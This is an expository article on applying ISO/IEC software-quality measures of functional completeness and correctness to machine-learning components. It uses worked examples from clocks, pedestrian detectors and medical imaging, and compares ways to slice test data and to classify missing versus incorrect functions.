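# Functional correctness and missing functions in machine-learning components that are never perfectly accurate

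## How software standards count missing and incorrect functions

Functional completeness and functional correctness are two measures of software quality. Completeness is how far a product provides all the functions in its specification, the statement of what the product must do. Correctness is how far the product gives correct results with the needed precision. A function here means something a product should do for its users, such as printing an invoice or detecting pedestrians, not a mathematical or programming function. Engineers measure completeness by counting missing functions and correctness by counting incorrect ones. These counts suit software that follows rules written by people, but they are much harder to apply to a machine-learning component, which is part of a larger system and gets its behaviour from training on data. Such a component has no list of separate functions, it can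 perform the same function correctly on one input and incorrectly on another, and its developers expect it to make some errors.

### The SQuaRE standards

Both measures belong to SQuaRE (Systems and software Quality Requirements and Evaluation), the ISO/IEC 25000 family of standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish it jointly. The family replaced ISO/IEC 9126, a 1991 standard that sorted software quality into six characteristics (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, 2019). The draft vocabulary from ISO/IEC (2026) defines quality as the degree to which a product satisfies or exceeds the stated and implied needs of the people and organisations with a stake in it.

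Product quality is too broad to measure directly, so *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC 25010, 2023) divides it into nine characteristics, including reliability, security and safety. The first, functional suitability, is how well a product's functions meet the stated and implied needs of its intended users under specified conditions. It has three parts. Functional completeness is the capability to provide a set of functions that covers all the specified tasks and the intended users' objectives. Functional correctness is the capability "to provide accurate results when used by intended users", and precision is one of its attributes. Functional appropriateness is the capability to provide functions that make the specified tasks and objectives easier to accomplish. The standard's example is a product that takes its user through only the necessary steps.

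A companion standard, ISO/IEC 25023, supplies the numbers that these definitions lack. Its published edition, ISO (2016), is due for revision, and the wording below comes from the January 2026 draft of its successor, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2026). The draft's catalogue entry, ISO's *Systems and software engineering*, lists it under its new number, ISO/IEC 25000-23, and as closed for voting.

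### The two formulas

Both measures have the form

X = 1 − A/B

Functional completeness is 1 − A/B, where A is the number of missing functions and B is the number specified. Functional correctness uses the same formula, but A is the number of incorrect functions and B is the number considered. Suppose an invoicing program should have 40 functions, but 2 are missing and 3 of the remaining 38 are incorrect. Its functional completeness is 1 − 2/40 = 0.95, and its functional correctness is 1 − 3/38, or about 0.92.

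A function counts as missing when a requirements specification, design specification or user manual lists it but the product cannot perform it. A function counts as incorrect when it does not provide "a reasonable and acceptable outcome" for its intended objective. A developer or tester checks each function against the requirements specification, by review or by test. The word "acceptable" allows an imperfect function to pass, but ISO/IEC sets no pass marks for its measures because the right value depends on the product, its integrity level and its users' needs.

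When evaluators measure correctness, B may include every function of the product or only those that a particular use requires, so a score of 1 does not show how many functions they evaluated. The definition of completeness includes the objectives of the intended users, but its formula counts only specified functions, so a function that users need but nobody specified does not count as missing. ISO/IEC assigns completeness to implementation and correctness to testing and operation, so engineers check for missing functions before they test the ones they have built.

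These counts have hardly changed between editions. Kuwajima and colleagues list the same numerators and denominators from the older standard, which called the completeness measure functional coverage. Some evidence also suggests that practitioners find the counts usable. In *The Applicability of ISO/IEC 25023 Measures to the Integration of Agents* (2018), Karnouskos, Sinha and colleagues assessed each of the older measures for software that connects autonomous programs to industrial controllers. On a five-point scale from very poor to very good, they rated functional coverage good and functional correctness very good, but a fair number of the other measures poor. These ratings are expert judgements, not trial results, but they do show that engineers of conventional systems understand correctness as the expected output for a specific input.

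Researchers who study AI-written code use "functional correctness" differently. On benchmarks such as HumanEval, which *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2026) discusses, a program is functionally correct if it passes a predefined suite of unit tests.

### A clock with 1,440 required steps

The counts work best where somebody can list everything the product should do. Cai, Sun and Dobbie give such a case in *Measuring the Quality of B Abstract Machines with ISO/IEC 25010* (2020). In the B method, engineers write a design as an abstract machine, with variables, their starting values and operations, each with a condition for when it may run. A program called a model checker then finds every state the machine can reach and every transition between states.

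Their example is a 24-hour clock with two variables, the hour and the minute. Its three operations add a minute, move to the next hour and start the next day. A correct clock makes 1,440 transitions, one for each minute of the day. Of these, 1,416 advance the minute within an hour, 23 move the clock from minute 59 to the next hour, and one takes it from 23:59 to 0:00.

One of the faulty clocks sets the minute to 1 instead of 0 when the hour changes, so that it jumps from 9:59 to 10:01. The fault produces 23 wrong transitions, one at every change of hour except midnight. It also costs the clock 46 required transitions. The 23 steps onto the full hour are gone, and so are the 23 steps from the full hour to one minute past, because a clock that never reaches 10:00 cannot leave it either. What remains is a clock with 1,417 transitions, 1,394 of them right. Cai and colleagues express the measures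 as shares of right transitions, which comes to the same thing as the standard's form:

Functional completeness = 1 − 46/1,440 ≈ 0.968

Functional correctness = 1 − 23/1,417 ≈ 0.984

The jump from 9:59 to 10:01 adds to both the missing and the incorrect counts, because an incorrect transition replaces a required one. Both counts are clear, since the required and actual transitions are finite lists that can be compared. When the right answer is fully known, near misses can also get partial credit. Each transition has five elements (the hour and minute before, the operation, and the hour and minute after), and a faulty change of hour gets four of them right. Partial credit raises completeness to 7,062/7,200, or about 0.981, and correctness to 7,062/7,085, or about 0.997.

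Cai and colleagues applied the method to a model of a Volvo cruise controller with about 27,000 states and transitions in total. They made an altered version by inserting, changing and deleting transitions. With the original's transitions as the requirement, the altered version scored 0.913 for completeness and 0.770 for correctness.

The same clock with the same fault can still score differently depending on what one counts as a function. If one counts the clock's three operations instead of its transitions, all three are present, so completeness is 1. One of them, the change of hour, goes wrong every time it runs, so correctness falls to about 0.67.

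### What the counts assume

The clock satisfies four conditions on which both formulas depend, and conventional software usually satisfies them well enough for the counts to be useful.

B cannot be counted without a list of functions. For conventional software, the list may come from itemised requirements or from a formal method of functional size measurement, such as the one in ISO/IEC 14143, where the unit is an elementary process that users require. ISO/IEC concedes that one piece of software can have several functional sizes, depending on the purpose and method of measurement, and that comparisons make sense only when both are the same. This is inconvenient for conventional software, but the problem is more basic for pedestrian detection, whose functions "cannot be defined strictly", as Kuwajima and colleagues put it.

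The completeness count also treats every function as either present or absent. When people write software as rules, a reviewer can usually see whether a function is there, such as an operation for changing the hour in the clock's design or a command for issuing refunds in an invoicing program. If a function is half-finished, the reviewer can find the unfinished part and decide how to count it.

Judging correctness requires a rule that separates right results from wrong ones. For the clock, the rule is arithmetic, where the minute after 9:59 is 10:00. For an invoice, it might be the tax code together with the price list. Both rules exist before the test and independently of the product, and two testers who apply the same rule will nearly always agree.

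A less obvious assumption is that a function behaves uniformly across its inputs. The correctness count gives each function a single mark, and a tester who has tried a few dozen invoices takes the result to hold for the thousands that nobody tried. This is never strictly true of real software, where a date routine may work all year and fail on 29 February. ISO/IEC therefore warns that the reported values depend on how adequate the test cases are and how well they cover exceptional conditions. The assumption is tolerable because a programmer who learns of a failure can repair it, for example by correcting the date rule so that the routine also works on 29 February. In the faulty clock, changing one character in the design from 1 to 0 removes all 23 wrong transitions and restores all 46 missing ones.

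### Training, test data and error rates

Developers build a machine-learning component without writing its rules themselves. They choose a model structure, in effect a long calculation with many undetermined numbers, and run a training algorithm that adjusts those numbers to fit a collection of examples, the training data. Kuwajima and colleagues at the car-parts maker DENSO contrast this inductive procedure with conventional engineering, where engineers deduce a design from requirements. A reviewer cannot look up a rule about children or umbrellas in the trained model of a pedestrian detector.

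Developers test the model on examples that they have kept out of training. Each test case has a reference label, the answer that somebody has recorded as right. The error rate is the share of cases in which the testers judge the output wrong, normally because it disagrees with the label, and accuracy is one minus the error rate. The labels replace the arithmetic rule used for the clock, but they are less reliable. Kuwajima and colleagues note that when a model gives a supposedly wrong answer while relying on a sensible region of the image, the label may be wrong. They also point out that developers commonly split one collection into training and test data. The two parts then resemble each other, but how closely either resembles the data the component will receive in operation is unknown or merely assumed.

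A confusion matrix shows which mistakes the model makes, which a single error rate does not. It has a row for each actual kind of object and a column for each answer the model can give. The following matrix is a hypothetical example from Kuwajima and colleagues of the performance a customer might require in fine daytime weather.

| Actual object | Answer: pedestrian | Answer: vehicle |
|---|---|---|
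| Pedestrian | 90% | 10% |
| Vehicle | 20% | 80% |

On a test set of 100 pedestrians and 100 vehicles, a model with this matrix makes 10 + 20 = 30 errors in 200 cases, an error rate of 15%. On 20 pedestrians and 180 vehicles, the same model makes 2 + 36 = 38 errors, or 19%. An error rate therefore depends on the test data as well as the model. Developers can also shift errors from one row to the other without retraining the model. Many models compute a score and output "pedestrian" if it is above a decision threshold. Raising the threshold makes the model mistake fewer vehicles for pedestrians but miss more pedestrians.

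If such a detector counts as one function in the formula for functional correctness, B is 1 and A is either 0 or 1, so the score can only be 1 or 0. If a single error makes the function incorrect, the detector scores 0 at an error rate of 15% and would still score 0 at 0.01%. If the evaluators find 15% acceptable, it scores 1, and later improvements cannot raise the score. Unlike the clock's error, the detector's errors cannot be fixed by changing a character. Kuwajima and colleagues observe that a trained model seldom reaches 100% accuracy on test data and that progress becomes harder as it gets close. ISO/IEC 25059, the separate standard for AI systems, changes the definition of functional correctness because these systems "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances", as quoted in arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*.

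The 2026 draft also contains a measure better suited to trained components, called functional accuracy. It again has the form 1 − A/B, but B is the number of test cases for one specific function, and A is the number of those cases that do not meet a specified threshold. The threshold applies to each test case, not to the function as a whole. In ISO/IEC's example, an object recognition function misclassifies 10 of 100 images and scores 0.9, which is its accuracy in the machine-learning sense. Evaluators may include this result in the measurement of functional correctness, but the notes to the measure give no rule for deciding whether a function that scores 0.9 counts as correct or incorrect. The closest guidance is a remark that values above, for example, 0.9 generally indicate high accuracy, depending on context, which does not cover the example's score of exactly 0.9.

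## What counts as one function in a trained model

Both formulas divide by B, a count of functions. Engineers can count an invoicing program's functions from its requirements, but for a trained model they first have to decide what to count. In *Adapting SQuaRE for Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Kuwajima and Ishikawa (2019) argue that engineers cannot do this in the usual way.

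### Why a model has no list of functions

The argument starts from conventional software. Engineers break a task into functions before they write any code, and give each function its own logical specification and its own implementation. Each function therefore corresponds, at least roughly, to a part of the program.

A trained model has no separate part for each function. It implements what Kuwajima and Ishikawa call a "large fuzzy function", such as recognising many kinds of objects in many situations. It uses the same parameters for all of them, and nothing in the model marks where one ability ends and another begins. Pedestrian detection, the example from Kuwajima and colleagues, could therefore be counted as one function or as many functions as there are kinds of pedestrian.

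The next premise is that the data set takes the place of the specification, because developers collect a data set and ask for a certain accuracy over the whole of it. Detecting the objects in a data set with 95% accuracy, for example, is a single requirement.

To apply the completeness formula anyway, Kuwajima and Ishikawa have to reinterpret its terms. They take the specified functions to be those that developers included in the training or test data, and the missing functions to be those of these that the model failed to learn. Finding either number requires counting the functions in a data set, but a data set consists of images and labels, and neither the model nor the accuracy target determines how to divide them into functions. They conclude that measuring completeness "does not make sense" for a large fuzzy function, and extend the conclusion to correctness and to the other SQuaRE measures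 that count successful functions, tasks or contexts of use.

The premise about the specification is the most open to challenge, because it describes a common practice, not a necessity. A customer can ask for the detection of children at night without knowing how to program it, and that gives a list of functions. Its entries have vague boundaries, but ISO/IEC concedes that conventional software can also have several functional sizes. Unlike a conventional program's structure, a trained model's structure hardly limits which lists are plausible, so people must supply the whole list and then divide the test data to match it.

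### Twenty affected combinations out of 1,464

Kuwajima and colleagues investigated how much of SQuaRE has this kind of problem. They checked 366 measurement elements, the quantities such as A and B that go into the formulas, against four traits of trained models: lack of a requirements specification, lack of a design specification, lack of robustness and lack of transparency. They judged that in 20 of the 1,464 combinations of element and trait, engineers could no longer measure the element as they would for a conventional system.

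| Trait of the trained model | Combinations affected | Example of an affected element |
|---|---|---|
| No requirements specification | 8 | Number of distinct contexts of use required |
| Lack of robustness | 7 | Number of failures detected during observation |
| No design specification, or lack of transparency | 5 | Number of components installed redundantly |

The lack of a requirements specification caused two problems. Four of the eight elements depend on preconditions, such as operating environments or permitted ranges of values, which are left implicit in the training data. The other four depend on a definition of the right behaviour, which is hard to write when inputs vary as much as pedestrians do.

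Robustness means that the output stays the same when the input changes slightly. Without it, a function judged correct in one test may be judged incorrect when a tester repeats the test with a slightly different image. Kuwajima and colleagues also classify rare failures under robustness. A limited observation period may not include any, which would make the failure count too low.

The 20 affected combinations make up only about 1.4% of the 1,464 judged, but they are not spread evenly. Fifteen concern product quality, three concern data quality, and two concern quality in use, which is how well a product serves its users in practice. Functional correctness has only two elements, and both are affected. Lack of robustness makes the number of incorrect functions uncertain, and the lack of a requirements specification makes the number of functions considered uncertain. The paper's itemised list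 gives the number of incorrect functions under both headings, apparently by mistake, since the explanation and summary table treat them as two elements. Each judgement was a yes or no, so the total reflects how many measures have a problem but not how serious the problems are.

Functional completeness is not among the 20. Kuwajima and colleagues marked neither the number of missing functions nor the number of specified functions as affected, although Kuwajima and Ishikawa rejected the same measure in the same year. Kuwajima and colleagues do not explain why, but the two results are compatible if they refer to different lists of functions. If the list covers the whole car and "detect pedestrians" is one entry, an inspector can see whether the car has a pedestrian detector. Completeness is then measurable, though it does not show which pedestrians the detector can find. Kuwajima and Ishikawa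 instead look for functions in the data and count one as missing if training failed to produce it, which requires test results and a division of the data.

The more lenient view still has a difficulty, because testers who cannot say how many functions to consider when they measure correctness probably cannot say how many were specified either. The standard bases both counts on the same requirements specification.

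### Dividing the data with domain experts

Kuwajima and Ishikawa's main fix is to split the data set into parts small enough that each counts as one function. They want people who know the application to choose the parts. For pedestrian detection, a part might cover one type of pedestrian in one weather condition. A part defined by a stated condition and treated as one function is a slice. Testers evaluate the model on each slice and then count slices instead of functions.

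The choice of data to split also matters. Kuwajima and Ishikawa object that accuracy on whatever test data is available is not completeness, because completeness is relative to a specification. They therefore propose that test data should include the functions in the requirements specification, and that training data should include the functions in the design specification. Operational data, collected while the product is in use, should supply the tasks used to measure quality in use.

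Kuwajima and colleagues propose the same roles for test and training data. They add that developers and customers should agree on the test data at the start, including the share of cases from each time of day and type of weather. They also suggest measuring the specification. Engineers would set out the requirements as a tree of claims, from general to specific, and calculate what share of the most specific claims has matching sample data. This would reveal any requirement that had no images, which an accuracy figure cannot do.

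The last repair is for a model that sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails at the same function. Kuwajima and Ishikawa suggest adding indices of uncertainty, such as bias and variance, to each measure. Kuwajima and colleagues suggest including the number of trials and the variance of the results. Neither proposal includes a formula or a rule for deciding when a success rate is high enough for the function to count as correct. The 2026 draft also lacks such a rule.

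### Overlaps and combinations

The slices people name tend to overlap. A child who crosses the road at night in the rain belongs to the slices for children, night and rain, so a detector that misses this child makes an error in three functions at once.

In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) tested the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 on 160 questions that required finding a code in a set of linked tables. It answered 102 correctly. It failed 52 of the 80 questions with a long chain of lookups (65%), but only 6 of the other 80 (7.5%). The analysis confirmed five properties associated with more errors. One was the long chain itself, and the other four were related combinations, such as a long chain with an indirectly worded question, which had an error rate of 72.5%. Repantis and colleagues interpret all five as signs of one common pattern. A tester who had treated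 each property as a separate function could have reported five incorrect functions for what is probably a single weakness.

Slices do not overlap if every case belongs to exactly one of them. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) defines such slices for automatic trains using an ontology, a structured description of everything that can occur on the line. The ontology divides each property into classes, such as short, medium and long distances to a signal. Each slice is a combination of one class from every property.

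Wiesbrock's rule for when to stop dividing, the uniformity hypothesis, is to continue until the failure rate is likely to be equal across samples from the same slice. This is weaker than the assumption that a conventional function behaves uniformly across its inputs, because some inputs in a slice can fail while others succeed. Wiesbrock admits that it is "hardly possible" to define such a division systematically with realistic resources, and recommends making the slices as fine as possible. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024), an earlier account of testing with ontologies, also left the best level of detail unresolved.

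Fine divisions require many tests because each added condition multiplies the number of combinations. In *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) described pictures of minivans by viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background, which gave 18,720 combinations, or slices. They tested 1,230 slices, chosen so that every combination of values for any three conditions appeared at least once. With 16 computer-generated pictures per slice, this took about 20,000 pictures, compared with about 300,000 for a full test.

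Some of the failures they found appear only when several conditions are combined. One classifier consistently recognised a minivan when only one condition changed. When the pictures showed a small orange minivan from behind, in front of a snowy forest, it classified 300 out of 1,000 as snowploughs. Separate slices for orange vehicles, rear views and snow would probably have missed this.

The minivan example also shows a problem with the uniformity hypothesis. VGG16, an older classifier, misclassified 25% of one set of generated pictures with this description as snowploughs, while the newer ConvNeXt-B misclassified 1%. Under Wiesbrock's rule, such pictures would need a separate slice for VGG16 but might not for ConvNeXt-B. The difference may be partly an artefact of the generated pictures, since on 16 matching photographs VGG16 made eight such mistakes and ConvNeXt-B made six. Even so, the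 rule depends on the failure rate of the model under test, so two models for the same job can have different values of B, and their scores would then not be comparable. For a quality measure, it seems better to fix the list from the requirements before testing, and to use finer slices for finding faults.

Another way to limit the number of combinations is to examine one condition at a time. In *Beyond Metadata*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) do this for medical images because the number of cases in each combination shrinks quickly as conditions are added. They estimate the risk of error separately for properties such as age group, sex and image quality, and leave out categories with too few cases.

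Measuring error rates by one attribute at a time can hide errors in combined groups. Suppose testers try a detector on 100 adults by day, 100 adults at night, 100 children by day and 100 children at night. It misses 20 adults at night and 20 children by day, and nobody else. The error rate is 10% for adults, for children, by day and at night, but it is 20% for adults at night and for children by day.

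A model can appear fair to each group separately but treat a combination of those groups unfairly, which fairness research calls fairness gerrymandering. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns et al., 2017) proved that checking a large family of combined groups is computationally equivalent to weak agnostic learning, which means finding a rule that predicts slightly better than chance when no rule fits the data perfectly. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes the check as hard in the worst case but manageable with standard machine-learning heuristics. Testers can therefore search for bad combinations, but they generally have no guarantee of finding the worst one.

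### Groups that nobody thought to name

Domain experts can only split a function along conditions they think of. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied what happens when an important condition is overlooked. One example is a model that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in a public collection of chest X-rays. They measured its performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model scores a random image with pneumothorax higher than a random image without it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

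The model detected pneumothorax with an overall AUC of 0.87. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube used to treat a pneumothorax. When the radiologist sorted the test cases by this feature, the AUC was 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without one. About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test data had a drain, so the overall AUC mostly reflected performance on treated patients, although untreated patients are the ones whose lives may depend on detection. In a requirements specification, "detect pneumothorax" looks like a single function, and few people would think to divide it by whether treatment has begun.

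A radiologist labelled subgroups of hip fractures by location and appearance. A model found 98.1% of all the fractures, but 91.1% of cervical fractures, a less common type, and 90.0% of subtle ones. Only 38 of the 643 cases were subtle fractures, so they had little effect on the overall rate.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe limits to both methods. Labelling subgroups in advance misses any that were left off the list, and a new treatment can make the list obsolete. Looking through errors depends on what the auditor happens to notice, and rare groups are easy to miss. They also tried clustering, in which an algorithm groups similar cases without being told what to look for. On the chest X-rays, drains appeared in 17% of the cases in a cluster with many errors and in 84% of those in a cluster with few. On a collection of bone and joint X-rays, the clusters did not usefully separate the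 known subgroups.

### Finding slices automatically

Slice discovery, which uses algorithms to search a model's results for groups of related errors, has since become its own research field. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) works with models that first predict named concepts, such as the size of a bird, and then derive their answer from these concepts. It groups errors by the concepts that contributed to them.

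Konforti and colleagues tested CB-SLICE on data sets with known weak slices. In one of these, land birds usually appear in front of land and water birds in front of water, so models tend to fail on the exceptions. For each known slice, they took the discovered slice that matched it best and checked its ten most typical cases. With CB-SLICE, 78% to 83% of these cases belonged to the known slice, depending on how the model was trained. An older method, Domino, reached 62% to 72%, and another, Spotlight, at most 5%. CB-SLICE also found errors that nobody had planned. In a task with pairs of handwritten digits, for example, the model systematically read certain 3s on the right as 2s.

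These results are useful for debugging, but they don't provide a value for B, because the user chooses the number of slices. Konforti and colleagues note that this choice is often heuristic, and propose using the point at which the method's training loss levels off. On the digit data this happened at about five to ten slices, although they had built only two weak groups into the data. They prefer many small, uniform slices to a few large ones, since a large slice may mix several causes of failure. That makes sense for someone repairing a model, but a customer who wants to know how many functions work may reasonably prefer larger slices. CB-SLICE also needs a list of concepts that describes the data well, so it may not isolate a failure that none of the concepts captures.

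Other methods rely on people to judge the slices. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) had an algorithm select errors in the detection of toxic comments for an annotator to check. On several slices, it reached competitive accuracy with 2% to 10% of the available information about which comments belonged to the slice. This saves labour, but people had already defined those slices. They may disagree about what a newly discovered slice is. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), different users formed different hypotheses about the same slice. Even when a description fitted most of the slice's images, the model did not necessarily do badly on all images of that kind. Two testers could therefore define different functions from the same slice.

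A search through many candidate slices will also find some that look weak by chance. To guard against this, Repantis and colleagues shuffled each property at random across the test cases to see how large a difference chance alone could produce, then checked the surviving properties on separate cases. On two public benchmarks for language models, none of the 48 properties they examined passed. With so few cases, the procedure would rarely have confirmed a difference of 5 to 15 percentage points, so the model may still have had weak slices there.

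Some slices may be real but have no name. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, used image frequencies to group X-rays by their balance of coarse and fine detail. The AUC varied more between these groups than between random groups of the same sizes, in some cases almost twice as much. Visible features of the images and the patients' demographics did not readily explain the differences. Metzen and colleagues likewise mention that images with a common geometric layout may be hard to describe in words. A program can pick out such a slice, but a customer could hardly have asked for it in advance, so it was never a specified function under the standard's definition. Engineers can add it to the specification after they find it, but this changes B, and possibly the score, even though the model stays the same.

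## Telling a missing function from an incorrect one

When a model fails on a slice of the data, evaluators have to decide whether the failure is a missing function, which lowers completeness, or an incorrect one, which lowers correctness. Engineers usually decide this for conventional software by reading the code, but they can learn very little from a trained model's parameters.

### Missing, wrong and extra defects

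*Orthogonal Defect Classification* (Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues, 1992) introduced a scheme for learning from the defects found during software development. The scheme sorts defects into eight types, including function, assignment and checking, and within each type it separates defects where something is missing from those where something is incorrect. The programmer who corrects a defect chooses its type, because the correction shows what sort of defect it was. An assignment defect takes a few lines of code to fix, whereas a function defect affects a significant capability and should require a formal design change.

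A standard from the engineers' association IEEE (2010), inactive since March 2020, sorts defects into three classes. A defect is missing if something that should be present is absent, wrong if something is incorrect, inconsistent or ambiguous, and extra if something is present that need not be. The classes suggest different repairs. Programmers add what is missing, change what is wrong and delete what is extra. Tian (2005) lists the same three actions in *Software Quality Engineering*.

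The distinction also helps to identify who made the mistake. IEEE's scheme records the activity in which each defect arose. If the requirements specification omits a function that customers need, the people who wrote it made the mistake, and testing the code against that specification will not reveal it. Chillarege and colleagues likewise trace function defects to the design stage, however late testers find them. In one IBM component with a troubled history, function defects grew to almost half of the total by the last period of development. Chillarege and colleagues took this as a sign that the design needed another review, rather than that the code needed more intensive testing.

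Both schemes classify flaws in documents and code, not in behaviour. IEEE calls such a flaw a defect, and uses "failure" for an event in which the product does not perform a required function within specified limits. A defect classified as "missing" does not always produce a missing function. If an invoicing program lacks a check for negative quantities, an existing function is incorrect. In Cai and colleagues' faulty clock, one wrong character made some transitions missing and others incorrect.

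Freie Universität Berlin's *On Defect Taxonomies* defines a defect as a deviation from the nearest, or most similar, correct document. For the invoicing program, the nearest correct version has an extra check, so the defect is a missing check. For a trained model, if a correct version with the same structure exists, it has the same number of parameters as the faulty one and differs only in their values. The comparison would therefore class every defect as incorrect rather than missing. Showing that a model's function is missing requires evidence other than a comparison of parameters.

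### One detector with four different counts

Suppose we judge by the model's behaviour, counting a function as missing if the model fails at it every time and as present if it succeeds at least once. In a hypothetical test, a detector misses 100 of 1,000 pedestrians. It misses 12 of 600 by day (2%) and 88 of 400 at night (22%). At night, it misses all 80 people with umbrellas but only 8 of the 320 without (2.5%).

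A different detector also misses 100 of the 1,000 people, but it misses 10% of every slice: 60 by day, 8 at night with umbrellas and 32 at night without. The table compares this uniform detector with the umbrella-blind one.

| Division of the 1,000 pedestrians | Functions | Missing in the umbrella-blind detector | Its completeness | Missing in the uniform detector | Its completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
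| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Day, night | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Day, night with umbrella, night without | 3 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 1 |
| Each image separately | 1,000 | 100 | 0.90 | 100 | 0.90 |

Only one of the four divisions shows any difference between the detectors. Splitting a slice further can never reduce the number of missing functions, because a detector that misses everyone in a slice also misses everyone in each part of it. Completeness can still rise, as it does here from 0.67 to 0.90, because splitting also increases the number of functions that are present. The last row cannot distinguish missing functions from incorrect ones, because each function has a single test case that either succeeds or fails, so no function can be present but unreliable.

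For a test with m failures and at least one success, completeness can be as low as 1/(m + 1) or as high as 1, depending on how the cases are divided into functions. If all the cases form one function, completeness is 1. If all the successes form one function and each failure forms its own, m of the m + 1 functions are missing, so completeness is 1/(m + 1). No division gives a lower score, because each missing function contains at least one failure, which limits their number to m, and at least one function must contain a success. With 100 failures, the same detector and test results can therefore score as low as 1/101, about 0.01, or as high as 1.

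This proves that a model and its test results do not determine how many functions are missing, but not that the count is arbitrary once someone has supplied a list of functions. If a customer and a supplier agree before the test on the three slices in the third row, both will find one missing function in the umbrella-blind detector. Only someone who already knows which cases failed can make the division that gives 0.01.

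The two detectors differ in more than how people describe them. The umbrella-blind detector's errors are concentrated on people with umbrellas, whether or not anyone calls this a missing function. If it missed each of these people independently with a probability of 10%, the chance of missing all 80 would be 10⁻⁸⁰.

Even with a fixed list, the rule has a problem. If the umbrella-blind detector found one of the 80 people, the function would count as present instead of missing, although the detector's miss rate on this group would fall only from 100% to 98.75%. A useful distinction needs a better basis than one lucky detection, and there are at least five candidates.

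### The specification

One option is to use the customer's specification to decide whether a function is missing. This is closest to SQuaRE's definition of a missing function. The specification exists before the test and does not depend on the model's results, and both parties can read it. This option works best when the contract has a separate entry for pedestrians with umbrellas at night and the detector finds none of them, because the supplier has then promised a function and not delivered it.

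Suppose instead that the contract has a single entry, "detect pedestrians, including those with umbrellas, by day and at night". The same detector, with the same 80 misses, now performs its one specified function 90% of the time, so the function is present, though perhaps incorrect. The customer wants the same thing in both cases, and only the way the contract lists it has changed. A specification can therefore determine how many functions there are, but not how badly a model must perform one before that function counts as missing.

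As in SQuaRE, a function that nobody specified cannot count as missing. If customers needed that function, IEEE would still class its omission as a defect in the requirements.

### The training data

We can also look at what the developers tried to teach the detector, treating the training data as a design specification, as Kuwajima and colleagues propose. If the data contained no pedestrians with umbrellas at night, the design omitted them, and it seems natural to call the function missing. If the data contained thousands of them and the detector still does badly, the developers attempted the function and got it wrong. Drawing the distinction this way helps developers decide whether to collect new images or find out why the existing ones did not help.

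But a model's training data doesn't always show which functions the model has. A detector that relies mainly on legs might find people under umbrellas even if it never saw an umbrella in training, so in practice it has that function. Conversely, the data might contain 500 people with umbrellas whom the annotators forgot to label, in which case training would teach the detector to ignore them.

The amount of data also matters. One umbrella in a million training images is hardly an attempt to teach the function, but no particular number marks where an attempt begins. If a component is trained on 500 correctly labelled umbrellas and fails to recognise any umbrellas, the function is incorrect under the training-data criterion, but Kuwajima and Ishikawa would call it missing.

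### Performance above chance

A model can succeed occasionally without having any relevant ability. Suppose a detector raises an alarm in a random 5% of night scenes. It will "find" about 4 of the 80 people with umbrellas, so the function would count as present under a rule that requires only one success. Testers can avoid this mistake by comparing how often the detector raises an alarm when a person with an umbrella is there and how often it does so when nobody is. If the two rates are equal, the alarms carry no information about such people, and the function is missing. People often use the same kind of test to check whether a general-purpose model has some capability.

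Comparing a model's accuracy with chance gives the wrong answer when the model does worse than chance. For example, a classifier might separate pedestrians from vehicles perfectly but swap the two labels. It would get every case wrong, while guessing would get about half right. Calling the function missing would be misleading, because the model has learned the distinction and a programmer could fix it by swapping the labels back. Testers could therefore count any clear departure from chance, in either direction, as evidence that the function is present.

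Very weak abilities remain a problem. On a balanced task with two answers, guessing could easily produce 52 correct answers out of 100. It would almost never produce 5,200 out of 10,000, which is the same success rate but four standard errors above chance. Testers would therefore reclassify the function from missing to present by collecting more cases, though it would be nearly useless either way.

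A model can also beat chance by using an ability other than the intended one. On the chest X-rays that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied, a model that recognised only chest drains would beat chance at detecting collapsed lungs but would be useless for untreated patients, who have no drain.

### Features inside the model

Two detectors might both miss all 80 people with umbrellas for different reasons. Most image detectors are neural networks, which pass an image through many layers of calculation. Engineers can record the intermediate results, called activations, and train a small classifier, known as a probe, to predict from them whether a person with an umbrella is present. If the probe succeeds for one detector and fails for the other, the first has extracted the relevant information but lost it before producing the answer, so its function is incorrect. The other has apparently never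 extracted the information, so its function is missing. Developers may be able to repair the final stage of the first detector without retraining the rest, which could save a lot of work.

Deciding what counts as representing a feature is difficult. The pixels contain all the information the detector receives about umbrellas, so a sufficiently powerful probe could learn to find people with umbrellas from the pixels alone. By that test, even an untrained model whose first layer copied the pixels would represent every visible feature. Limiting the probe to simple calculations avoids this result, but whether a feature counts as represented then depends on the limit chosen. Conversely, the detector that relies on legs might find everyone under an umbrella without representing umbrellas.

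Kuwajima and colleagues also caution that engineers can observe a network's activations without understanding what is going on. One technique they describe records activation patterns after training and warns when an input in operation produces an unfamiliar one. If people with umbrellas triggered this warning, it would suggest that training had not covered them. It would not show that the detector missed them, since a model can give the right answer to an unfamiliar input.

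### The repair that works

The last candidate comes from Chillarege and colleagues, who classify a defect by its correction. If developers can make the detector find people with umbrellas by changing a setting, the function was present but incorrect. If they have to train it on something new or install another sensor, the function was missing. This keeps the practical purpose of the conventional distinction, which is to help people decide what to do. It also classifies defects from completed work, which Chillarege and colleagues consider more reliable than asking programmers where they think a defect came from.

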